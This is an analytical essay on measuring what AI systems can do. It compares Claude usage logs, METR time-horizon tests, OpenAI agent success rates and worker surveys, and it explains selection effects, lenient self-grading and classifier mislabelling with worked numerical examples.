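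The AI would pass the test whether there was a barrier or nobody had tried using it, so we can't tell which from the test alone. Comparing clinics alone isn't enough either, because clinics that allow AI may have more enthusiastic staff or simpler cases. Choosing at random which clinics get the demonstration deals with that problem.

A task can be missing from the logs for more than one reason. A clinic might ban AI from handling prescription refills because an early version missed a dangerous drug interaction, then keep the ban after a later version had become reliable. The log would contain no refills throughout, so only a new test would reveal that the AI could now handle them.

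For now, a barrier seems the most likely explanation. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal constraints, the need for particular software and the need for a person to check the result as common reasons for slow adoption, and all three plausibly apply to prescriptions. Permission alone may not remove the barrier. In interviews by Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. A clinic might likewise have to decide who reads the AI's recommendations, and when, before they saved any time.

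### Common uses that benchmarks leave out

Tasks can also be common in the logs but missing from benchmarks. Miller and Tang calculated what share of the activity in Claude's 100 most common tasks fell into each of their six categories of use. The table lists each category's share and the benchmark Miller and Tang matched to it. The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can belong to several categories.

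| Use | Share of activity | Best-matched benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that AI has built |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena's votes on creative writing |
| Finding information | 16.6% | SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions |
| Summarizing | 16.6% | MRCR, which tests retrieval from long artificial texts |
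| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The benchmarks AI companies usually reported covered only technical assistance, finding information and summarizing. Miller and Tang had to search more widely to find a benchmark for generating text.

The figure for reviewing work makes the gap look larger than it is, because Miller and Tang put the most common task, modifying software to correct errors, under both technical assistance and reviewing work. Many benchmarks cover software repair, and the gap is in the rest of reviewing work, such as commenting on the tone of an email or the structure of a report. Miller and Tang assigned the categories from O\*NET descriptions and wrote their own example prompts, so the shares are estimates of what users wanted. They collected the benchmark scores in May 2025, and newer benchmarks such as GDPval may have narrowed the gap.

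Logs show demand for this kind of help even though it is awkward to grade. They also record follow-up requests, while most of the benchmarks Miller and Tang reviewed use a single prompt. None of the benchmarks they chose directly measures how much time or effort the AI saves, but a log can at least show how many rounds a user needed.

A usage log can contain a hundred thousand edited emails without recording whether the edits were good. Benchmark developers grade the answers, and they can include tasks that no user has requested.

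Structuring data makes up only 4% of the logged activity and has no benchmark. Miller and Tang's definition of it includes keeping accurate records of transactions, which is a large part of bookkeeping, so an AI could be excellent or poor at bookkeeping without the logs or the benchmarks showing it. Developers could write a bookkeeping benchmark without waiting for more users, because sets of accounts with known errors are easy to make and grade.

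## Success rates on tasks that users chose to bring

In January 2026 Anthropic began to estimate how often Claude did what users asked. Claude read the transcript of each conversation in the sample and judged whether the task had succeeded. By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 and in 49% of API requests. Both rates cover only tasks that users attempted. Appel and colleagues compared the logs with a test in which researchers had picked the tasks, and found that the two gave very different estimates of how long a task Claude could handle.

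### Two hours, 3.5 hours and 19 hours

The test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and the AI may need only ten minutes.

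Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours on METR's software tasks. Appel and colleagues calculated comparable figures for Anthropic's November sample, in which the same model handled most of the conversations.

| | METR's test | Claude API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at which half of tasks succeed | About 2 hours | About 3.5 hours | About 19 hours |
| Who chose the tasks | METR | Business customers and developers | Users |
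| Source of task lengths | Timed people | Claude's estimates | Claude's estimates |
| Who judged success | METR | Claude | Claude |
| What counts as one attempt | A whole task without help | One request and one reply | A whole conversation |

For the logs, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need for each request without AI. Appel and colleagues averaged these times and the success rates for each O\*NET task with at least 100 conversations, then fitted a straight line to the averages. In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the line reached 50% only when extended beyond the data to 19 hours.

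### What the straight line assumes

Fitting a straight line means assuming that every extra hour of work lowers the success rate by the same number of points. Suppose the Claude.ai line passes through 67% at 3 hours, which is close to the average for all conversations. To reach 50% at 19 hours, it must fall by 17 points in 16 hours, or just over one point an hour. Small changes in this slope greatly change when the line reaches 50%. At 1.5 points an hour, it would do so at about 14 hours, and at 0.75 points an hour, at about 26.

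The line can't be right for very long tasks, because it would reach zero at about 66 hours and give a three-week project a negative success rate. Success might also drop suddenly once a job becomes too big for one conversation. Averaging by O\*NET task would hide such a drop, since a label like "modifying software to correct errors" covers both fixing a misplaced comma and repairing a whole program. The 19-hour figure is therefore good evidence that success on Claude.ai barely declines over the range of tasks people usually bring, but it is a poor guide to how often 19-hour tasks succeed.

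A line that weighted all API requests equally would pass through their averages, a 49% success rate and a length of 1.7 hours. Because the line slopes downward, it would cross 50% at less than 1.7 hours. The published line crosses 50% at a longer task length, probably because it was fitted to averages for each O\*NET task, so a task with 200 requests could count as much as one with 100,000. For a typical API request, then, the 50% point may be no longer than the 2 hours in METR's test.

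### Claude as the judge of its own work

Claude judges success from the transcript alone. If it gives a payroll clerk a wrong total and she discovers the mistake the next day, the conversation will look successful unless she returns to the same chat to complain.

Appel and colleagues tried several ways of asking Claude whether a task had succeeded, and compared its answers with a researcher's ratings of a small set of Claude.ai conversations whose users had sent feedback. Answers to a simple question matched the ratings better than answers to a detailed one. For the API, they used a mixture of internal and artificial data. They describe the resulting measures as "directionally accurate". The measures can support comparisons such as the 61% success rate for software requests against 78% for help with everyday life, but they are too imprecise to locate the point where a nearly flat line crosses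 50%.

Suppose the judge recognizes every success but also passes 20% of failures. A logged success rate of 50% then corresponds to a true rate of 37.5%. Lenient grading also flattens the curve of success rate against task length. If Claude's true success rate is 70% on short tasks and 30% on long ones, the logged rates will be 76% and 44%. Mistakes in long tasks may be harder to spot, so the judge might pass 10% of failures on short tasks and 40% on long ones. The logged rates would then be 73% and 58%, and a true drop of 40 points would appear as a drop of 15.

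People also often disagree about whether a conversation succeeded. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, researchers at Cornell and Microsoft had a small OpenAI model label whether users' tasks had been completed. Two people who labeled a sample agreed on 62% of the conversations, which is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. The sample had unusually many rare labels, and after correcting for this the researchers estimated agreement of 72% and 81% on ordinary conversations.

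In many of the WildChat conversations that the model marked as incomplete, the user had no definite task and had typed only a greeting. The researchers therefore treat the label as a sign of how concrete the task was. Anthropic used a different model and a different question, so its labels may be better, but it compared them with human ratings on only a small sample.

Errors in the estimated task lengths also affect these figures. Appel and colleagues report that Claude's time estimates correlate with the time people actually spent on software tasks, but the estimates could still be consistently too long. If they were 75% too long, the API figure would fall from 3.5 hours to 2, the same as METR's. To bring the Claude.ai figure down from 19 hours to 2, the estimates would have to be nine or ten times the real times, so bad estimates alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

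### Users who split up the work

On METR's test, the AI has to finish the whole task alone, while a person using Claude.ai can check each piece of work before asking for the next. Suppose an eight-hour job consists of eight steps, and Claude gets each one right 90% of the time. If one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, Claude succeeds 43% of the time. If a user catches every mistake and has Claude retry that step once, Claude gets each step right 99% of the time and the whole job right 92% of the time.

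The improvement in this example is real, and an employer deciding whether to buy Claude for its staff should count it. But the 92% success rate depends partly on the user's ability, so the employer couldn't expect it after removing the person who checked the steps.

Splitting a job can also remove it from the long end of the curve. If a user divides an eight-hour job into one-hour steps and opens a new conversation for each, the log contains eight one-hour tasks and no eight-hour task. The problem is more severe in API records because each one contains a single exchange. An agent could make fifty API requests that each looked reasonable and still fail at a day's work, and the log would contain fifty short tasks, most of them successful.

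### How selection flattens the curve

Both logs also depend on which tasks people choose to bring. Appel and colleagues suggest that API customers choose tasks that suit automation, while Claude.ai users choose ones that benefit from back-and-forth. The earlier covariance formula applies separately to tasks of each length, so selection can distort the curve's shape as well as its level.

Suppose a quarter of all eight-hour tasks are well specified, meaning that the instructions are complete and the necessary files are at hand. An AI succeeds at 60% of these and 6.7% of the rest, so its success rate across all eight-hour tasks is 20%. Users have learned that the AI usually fails at vague eight-hour tasks, so 90% of the eight-hour tasks they bring are well specified. The success rate in the log is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 6.7%, or about 55%.

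The example can also include one-hour tasks, of which the AI completes 80%. Users don't bother to select among these because they lose little when the AI fails, so the log shows the correct success rate of 80%.

| | One-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks | Straight line reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 80% | 20% | 4.5 hours |
| Tasks in the log | 80% | 55% | 9.3 hours |

Selection has doubled the apparent time horizon of the same AI, but the selection had to be very strong. For well-specified tasks to rise from 25% of all eight-hour tasks to 90% of those in the log, users must be 27 times as likely to bring a well-specified task as one that is not. If they were three times as likely, half of the eight-hour tasks in the log would be well specified and the success rate would be 33%. Nobody has measured how strongly Claude's users select their long tasks, so it is unclear whether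 selection alone can explain a curve as flat as the one for Claude.ai.

In Anthropic's logs, the figure for Claude.ai is more than five times the figure for the API. Help from users may better explain this gap than selection or lenient grading, which could affect both logs, because Claude.ai conversations include users' corrections and API records don't. The two logs also contain different tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

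Anthropic could draw a random sample of requests from consenting users, have Claude attempt each one without the user's later messages, and have experts grade the results. If the success rate fell well below the rate in the log, the users' help and the lenient judge must have raised the logged rate. If Claude still did much better on these requests than on a random sample of ordinary work of the same length, the remaining difference would come from how users chose which tasks to bring.

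Economists already use these success rates in their forecasts. When Appel and colleagues multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, their productivity forecast fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data. This adjustment accounts only for failures on the tasks people brought to Claude. If people don't bring the harder instances of those tasks, success rates would drop as AI use spreads to them, and even the reduced estimates would be too high.

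### Why long-standing users succeed more often

If choosing and describing tasks well is a skill, experienced users should have higher success rates. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that conversations with people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than conversations with everyone else.

Experienced users also brought different work. Their share of use for work was 7 points higher, and they less often handed over a whole task with little discussion. Requests that came from especially experienced users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newcomers were more likely to want haikus or sports scores. To account for these differences, Anthropic's economists compared users within the same O\*NET task and the same narrow group of requests, such as valuing specific companies. The gap in success rates shrank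 to about 3 points, or about 4 points when they also adjusted for the Claude model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal life.

Anthropic offers three possible explanations for the remaining gap:

- **Learning.** People may get better at using Claude with practice.
- **Differences between cohorts.** People who signed up early may have been more technical from the start.
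- **Survivorship.** People who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, so they don't appear among the long-standing users.

Survivorship alone could produce the whole gap, even if no user learned anything. Suppose Claude succeeds 80% of the time on the work that half of newcomers bring, and 60% of the time on the work the other half bring. The average success rate is 70%. Six months later, 70% of the first group still use Claude, but only 30% of the second group do. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the average success rate among the remaining users is 74%.

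Comparing users within the same task only partly removes the differences between their requests. When two people ask Claude to value a company, one may attach five years of audited accounts and the other a press release. The first will usually get a better answer.

A user may learn to explain tasks better, which makes Claude more useful for the same work. She may also learn which tasks to avoid, which raises her success rate without expanding the range of work Claude can do for her. Both kinds of learning could contribute to the 4-point gap, but only better explanations would help with the payroll reconciliation she now does by hand.

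Following the same people over time would separate learning from the other explanations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* does this for users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The researchers sampled 11,905 users and studied their 812,650 conversations from April to September 2024. They left out anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most users in the sample would be new.

More active Copilot users completed more tasks and brought more complex and professional ones, but they already differed from less active users early on. As individuals continued to use Copilot, their task completion rose by only 0–2%. Across the habits the researchers studied, changes in individuals were about a third as large as changes in the whole population and about a tenth as large as differences between light and heavy users. Most of the change in the population came from new users who behaved differently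 from earlier ones.

This favors the cohort explanation over learning, at least for a chat product in 2024. The study covered only six months, and the weak labels for task completion could hide some improvement. People might also learn more from using an agent for complicated work than from looking things up, and lookups still made up about half of Copilot conversations at the end of the period.

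Newcomers changed the mix of tasks on the two services in opposite directions. On Copilot, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2% between April and September 2024, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. On Claude, newcomers in early 2026 brought more casual requests than established users did. A company whose overall success rate changed could easily attribute this to its model when the cause was a change in who had signed up.

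Researchers who use WildChat, the public collection, to estimate how often AI satisfies ordinary users are likely to overestimate it. WildChat users' mix of tasks most closely resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users, and completion rose with activity only up to about five days of use. Even the least active WildChat users completed at least 70% of their tasks in every category except finding websites. Comparisons between individual WildChat users are less reliable because the researchers had to identify users by network address.

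### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

People who build AI systems are probably unusually good at choosing tasks for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

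The success rate depended heavily on the kind of task. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not explain all of the rise since March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise lists stronger models and better choices of task as possible causes.

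If all two-to-four-hour tasks belonged to one of those two kinds, and agents' success rates stayed fixed at 79% and 25%, each 10-point increase in monitoring's share of the tasks would raise the overall rate by 5.4 points. For the change in mix to produce the whole 23-point rise, monitoring's share would have to grow by about 43 points in seven months, which seems unlikely without some improvement in the agents.

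When both the agents and the mix of tasks change, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change in the overall success rate. The shares and most of the success rates in this table are invented, but they produce OpenAI's overall figures of 23% and 46%.

| Kind of task | Share in March | Success in March | Share in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 10% | 50% | 40% | 79% |
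| Everything else | 90% | 20% | 60% | 24% |

The overall rate would be 29.5% with the March mix of tasks and the October success rates, so better agents would account for 6.5 of the 23 points. It would be 32% with the October mix and the March success rates, so better agents would account for 14 points. Both calculations are legitimate, and they differ because the agents improved most at the kind of task that became more common. OpenAI could publish both, since it has the share and success rate for each kind of task.

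The mix of tasks changed during the year. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, found that agents were doing notably more technical help and monitoring of runs, and that people were delegating more higher-level and longer tasks to them. The growth in monitoring would tend to raise the success rate, while the higher-level and longer tasks would tend to lower it.

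Two other facts suggest that the agents really did improve. The success rate rose in both length bands, so a shift toward shorter tasks can't explain the increase. The Rundown AI also reports that agents' daily running time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher. People who delegate that much have probably gone beyond the few tasks they were sure would work, although agents may have spent some of the extra hours monitoring training runs. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that they improved.

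According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led, weighted by the time people would need for each task. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This measure is less sensitive to which tasks people delegate, because withholding hard tasks can raise OpenAI's success rate but wouldn't raise Claude's share of all the work. Part of the measure relies on ratings generated by Claude, so it still depends on how accurately a model judges the work.

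Claude looked better in Anthropic's logs than on METR's test, but OpenAI's figures make its agents look worse than METR's results would suggest. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.5, released almost a year earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours on METR's test. This doesn't show that the newer agents were weaker, because OpenAI counted only successes without intervention, and real research tasks may be less clearly defined than METR's. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents hard tasks because a failed attempt takes little of their own time.

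In the September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so including those successes more than doubles the success rate for tasks of that length. The September analysis also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a third of all tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 60% of the others, their success rate over all tasks could be anywhere from 40% to 73%.

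### Better models with the same success rate

A success rate in a log can also stay level while the AI improves. Appel and colleagues point out that users may respond to a better model by giving it harder versions of the same O\*NET task.

Suppose an AI's success rate starts at 100% for the shortest tasks and falls by 10 points for each hour a task takes. People bring it only tasks with at least a 50% chance of success, which means tasks of up to five hours. If they bring equal numbers of every length, the average success rate in the log is 75%. A new model's success rate falls by only 5 points an hour, so people now bring it tasks of up to ten hours, and the average is still 75%. The new model would succeed on 87.5% of the old mix of tasks, but the log now includes longer tasks too.

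Users of coding agents seem to be bringing bigger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that people shifted toward longer and harder tasks as Codex, its coding agent, improved. By May 2026, 70.2% of individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had done so for work of more than eight hours, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). A model estimated these lengths from a 0.1% random sample of individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their requests. These shares also exaggerate the change if people send more requests than before, because each request is another chance to cross the threshold.

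An Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 avoids that problem by looking at the typical task. Anthropic estimated the value of tasks by comparing them with advertisements for freelance work. The typical task's estimated value rose by about 25% on average over the seven months, with increases in almost every kind of work.

On Claude.ai, by contrast, requests became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026, as casual users joined and programmers moved to Claude Code. The education needed to understand the average prompt fell from 12.2 years to 11.9. A rise in the success rate on Claude.ai over those months could therefore have come from easier requests, and Claude could have improved at the work in Claude Code even if its success rate there stayed level.

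Comparing two models in the same log has the same problem, because users also choose which model to use for each task. Among paying Claude.ai users in February 2026, Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, handled 55% of computer and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. Its share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every additional $10 an hour earned by people who do the task for a living. If Opus and a cheaper model had equal success rates in the log, Opus would probably be the better model, since users give it more of the difficult work.

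A company could hold the difficulty constant by saving a random sample of requests and giving it to each new model. The sample would still reflect what people chose to bring when the company collected it, and newer models would eventually complete nearly all of it. METR has reached the same limit with tasks it chose itself. Its *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR needs longer tasks to find out where newer models fail.

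## What surveys of workers and non-users find that logs miss

A sample of real requests contains nothing about the work people did without AI, so researchers have to ask people about that work, including those who don't use AI at all.

### Ten tasks per worker

Bick and colleagues based their adoption rates on four survey waves, in August and November 2025 and in February and May 2026, each with about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Workers said they did, on average, 4.7 of the ten activities that O\*NET rates as most important for their occupation. Those who used generative AI at work then ticked the activities they regularly used it for.

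By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call this use "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations and 40% of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but the highest rate for any task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Only 2.8% of tasks had rates above 50%, so for almost every task in the survey, most of the people who do it don't regularly use AI for it.

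A task can look common in a log even when few of the people who do it for a living use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure was 67% for data entry keyers, but only 27% of the keyers in the survey used AI at work. Both figures can be right, because a small number of keyers, or people in other jobs who copy out tables, can send enough requests for the task to appear in the log.

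The adoption rates are fairly stable across waves. The rates for November 2025 correlated at 0.73 to 0.76 with those from the other three waves, so the differences between tasks are unlikely to be mostly noise.

### How far the survey and the logs disagree

To compare their results with logs, Bick and colleagues turned the survey answers into task shares, counting one use each time a worker reported using AI for a task. They calculated shares for the same 332 activities from published data on ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, and repeated the comparison after merging the activities into 37 groups and then 9. In these comparisons, a correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

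| Sources compared | 332 activities | 37 groups | 9 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

At the most detailed level, the logs differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the survey. Most of the difference comes from a few very common tasks. In each comparison between the survey and a log, a single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference.

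Correlations based only on task rank are higher, at 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the logs and 0.62 to 0.69 among the logs. The three logs are therefore fairly similar in which tasks are common or rare, but they differ in the most common tasks' share of total use. This similarity gives some support for using the logs to find rare tasks.

Use is also much more concentrated in the logs. The ten largest activities account for 46% of use in the Claude data, 53% in the ChatGPT data and 61% in the Copilot data, but only 22% in the survey.

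### Editing as a catch-all

The activity "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use but 0.1% of AI use in the survey. Bick and colleagues attribute this gap to how O\*NET describes work. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose O\*NET list includes editing. Many others edit too, but O\*NET counts their editing as part of a task with a larger purpose, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. A paragraph and a request to tighten it usually don't show what the user's job is, so a classifier labels the task as editing.

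The same thing can happen with research. If an economics professor asks an AI to analyze data for a study, the matching task on the professor's O\*NET list is "Research topics in area of expertise", but a classifier might well choose a task about analyzing data, which isn't on that list.

Logs undercount tasks with broad purposes because classifiers put many of the requests under generic tasks. About 43% of workers are in occupations that include "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", and a third of those who do this task use AI for it. It has the largest share of any activity in the survey, at 4.1%, but its share is 0.2% in the Claude data and rounds to zero in the other two logs. A restaurant manager who has an AI rewrite a message about new shifts might tell a survey that AI helps her direct operations, while a classifier would put the request under editing. An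 analyst looking for gaps in these logs would therefore find management almost absent, even though many managers use AI for it.

The survey's labels, by contrast, can overstate what the AI did. The restaurant manager can truthfully tick "direct operations" when the AI has only edited her writing, which doesn't show that it could run the restaurant. The classifier's label, "editing", may be more useful for judging what AI can do.

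Bick and colleagues conclude that classifiers' confusion between similar tasks explains only part of the disagreement with the survey. If it were the main cause, merging those tasks would remove most of the disagreement. Merging raises the correlation with the survey above 0.5 for ChatGPT and Claude but hardly helps for Copilot, though a correlation across nine groups is a rough measure.

The catch-all categories also differ between the logs. Editing accounts for 15.1% of use in the ChatGPT data but 3.7% in the Claude data and 1.6% in the Copilot data. The largest activity is designing computer systems in the Claude data, at 16.7%, and gathering information in the Copilot data, at 23.2%. If requests were sorted into generic categories at the same rate in every log, the same category should rank first in all three. Some of the difference probably reflects how people use the products, since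 many programmers use Claude and the Copilot data comes from a product attached to a search engine.

Differences in counting probably matter too. A worker who has AI edit something twenty times a day counts only once in the survey but repeatedly in the logs, so the logs would look more concentrated even if every task were labeled correctly. The comparison by Bick and colleagues doesn't separate this effect from misclassification.

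### Whether non-use depends on the task or the person

AI use varies more with the worker than with the task. In Bick and colleagues' data on 55,634 worker-task pairs, the task explained 11% of the variation in whether workers used AI. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this to 13%, while adding the individual worker instead raised it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work and others for very little, and these basic characteristics hardly help to predict who does which. If people mainly avoided AI for tasks it does badly, workers who do the same task would tend to make the same choice, and the task would explain more of the variation.

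The 11% figure understates how much the task matters, because yes-or-no choices are hard to predict. If workers used AI in 7% of cases for half of all tasks and in 33% for the other half, adoption would be almost five times as high in the second half, yet the task would explain only about 11% of the variation.

Still, the result weakens the argument that people don't use AI for a task because AI can't do it. If 40% of the people who prepare a certain kind of report use AI for it, the other 60% can't all be abstaining because no AI can help. If a service attracts mostly people from that 60%, the task might not appear in its log at all.

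This argument doesn't extend to tasks that nobody surveyed used AI for, such as driving trucks. "The person" includes the worker's attitude, whether their employer forbids AI or pays for it, and their own version of the task. For example, two people may both tick "prepare reports" when one fills in a standard form and the other investigates accidents, and the AI may be good only at filling in the form. Respondents who tick every box, or hardly any, also make individuals look more consistent than they are.

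Bick and colleagues also looked for work with much less AI use than its theoretical exposure would predict. Much of it was clerical or medical:

| Occupation or task | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Prescribing medical treatments or devices | 26% | 5% |
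| Checking materials or documents for accuracy or compliance | 28% | 8% |

The researchers suggest confidential data, compliance rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills as reasons for not using AI. These are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the kind of work. They could have tested them by asking people who did a task without AI whether they had tried AI and given up, weren't allowed to use it, or had never considered it.

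### Whether use spreads from task to task

One reason people differ so much may be experience with AI on other tasks. Bick and colleagues looked for this effect in three ways.

The researchers first compared people who already used AI six months before the survey with people who had started since. The experienced group used it for 0.4 more tasks, after adjusting for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks each person did. Experience may not explain this difference, because early users were probably keener on AI to begin with, as the researchers recognize.

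The second comparison is meant to avoid that problem. Suppose two office workers both write reports. One also analyzes data, which many people do with AI, and the other arranges deliveries, which nobody in the survey did with AI. If the first worker is more likely to use AI for her reports, practice using it for data analysis may be the reason. Her own use of AI for data analysis would partly reflect how keen she is on AI, so the researchers instead used the adoption rate among other people who do that task. Comparing workers within the same broad occupational group, they estimated that a 10-point rise in AI use across a worker's other tasks raises use on the task in question by 5.4 points.

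This method assumes that, within a group, people who like AI are no more likely than others to end up in jobs with more AI-friendly tasks. That is doubtful because the groups are broad. Programmers and help-desk staff, for example, both count as computer workers. Comparing people within detailed occupations would be more convincing, but people in the same detailed occupation do such similar tasks that little variation remains. The estimate from that comparison falls to 1.3 points and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Bick and colleagues report it for transparency and call it unreliable.

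Another possible objection is that a worker whose other tasks are analytical may write more analytical reports, which could suit AI better even if she had learned nothing from those tasks.

For the third comparison, the researchers used the same method and estimated that using AI at work makes people about 50 percentage points more likely to use it outside work. This again assumes that people who are keen on AI aren't more likely to take AI-friendly jobs.

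The three results are all consistent with use spreading through learning, but an unmeasured difference in enthusiasm could also produce each of them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which followed the same Copilot users for six months in 2024, found only small changes in individuals' habits. Learning may be slower than the survey results suggest, or may depend on having a job that gives people a reason to experiment.

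### What non-users need help with

A list of occupational tasks leaves out what people do at home, and people who have never used AI may not know what to ask of it. In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) studied people in the United States who rarely or never used chat models such as ChatGPT. They interviewed 23 people in spring 2024, 14 of whom had never used a chat model. A year later they surveyed 230 people online, of whom 136 used chat models every few months or never and 94 used them often.

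In 15 trial sessions before the interviews, the researchers found that non-users found it very hard to imagine what a chat model could do for them. Showing them examples would have suggested that those were the correct uses, so the researchers asked what people found tedious or difficult in their daily lives before demonstrating ChatGPT.

Over half of the interviewees mentioned domestic work, including the planning behind it. One person wanted help finding a time to see students from two grades together. Another struggled to coordinate several people and keep them within a budget. A third had been looking for a dentist for almost two years and blamed clinics' online scheduling. One had left a nursing course partly because she wasn't comfortable with computers. 70% of the interviewees said they had no trouble with calculations or creative work.

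Zhou and colleagues then searched research on language technology for tests of such work and found few:

- Tests of question answering mostly ask for short facts. Interviewees wanted advice that fitted their own circumstances, for instance on pensions, insurance or immigration.
- Tests of agents that use websites concentrate on shopping, restaurants and travel. Interviewees had trouble with healthcare sites and with submitting documents.
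- Work on scheduling with language models dealt with computer systems. Interviewees had to fit together the timetables of families and colleagues.

The researchers sketch a test in which someone due for surgery in a week asks how to change their routine until then. Graders would judge whether the person understood the situation better and felt in control. A program couldn't easily judge that, and the same difficulty has kept similar tasks out of other benchmarks.

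In the online survey, people chose the three most important of ten kinds of task. Non-users were over four times as likely as regular users to choose physical tasks, such as cleaning and cooking, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Regular users more often chose creative tasks, writing and reading, and dealing with technology.

People can consider a task important without wanting an AI's help with it. When asked which tasks caused them the most trouble, users and non-users gave similar answers for many of the ten kinds of task. A chat model can also do only part of some tasks, such as planning a week of meals but not cooking them. The survey therefore supports the claim that non-users have a different mix of tasks in their lives more strongly than the claim that they would bring this mix to an AI.

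The interviews are more informative about why those tasks are missing from logs. Many interviewees were willing to use a chat model but found new technology hard to learn or had nobody to teach them. One had heard about ChatGPT from her younger sister, who promised to show her how it worked, but they never got around to it. Few had enough experience with chat models to know what they did badly, so the absence of these interviewees' tasks from a log is almost no evidence about AI's abilities. Zhou and colleagues recruited the interviewees through personal contacts, and 19 of the 23 were women, so the interviews can't show how common each need is.

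The tasks workers want automated can also differ from the tasks that appear in logs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked workers which of their tasks they would like AI agents to automate. The ten occupations whose workers wanted automation most, on average, accounted for only 1.26% of use on Claude.ai in December 2024 and January 2025. The comparison doesn't adjust for how many people work in those occupations, so ten small occupations would have a small share of use even if everyone in them used Claude.

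### What Claude's users think AI could do

Anthropic began surveying its users in April 2026 and linked their answers to records of their Claude use. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, leaving about 9,700 people.

Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, choosing from five bands between "almost none" and "nearly all". Anthropic calls this reported exposure. It was higher in occupations with higher observed exposure, but consistently exceeded observed exposure. Users seem to think AI could do a good deal of work that doesn't appear in Claude's logs.

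Part of this gap may arise because observed exposure covers all of an occupation's tasks, while workers consider only the tasks they do themselves. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks and people have handed four of them over completely to Claude, its observed exposure is 40%. A worker who does only five of the ten, including those four, could truthfully answer 80%. Anthropic offers this explanation and adds that its survey disproportionately reached people who use AI a lot. Respondents may also have had other companies' products in mind.

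The remaining gap consists of untested opinions. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said it lacked the judgment and awareness of context their work required. Experienced people also stressed building trust and managing others. They may know of difficulties that newcomers haven't met yet, or they may have harder jobs, in which case both groups could be right about their own work.

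People who more often handed whole tasks to Claude also reported that AI could do more of their work. Anthropic points out that these users may have learned what AI can do by delegating to it, or may have delegated because they already believed it was capable. If the belief came first, it shaped both their survey answers and their logs, so the two are not independent evidence.

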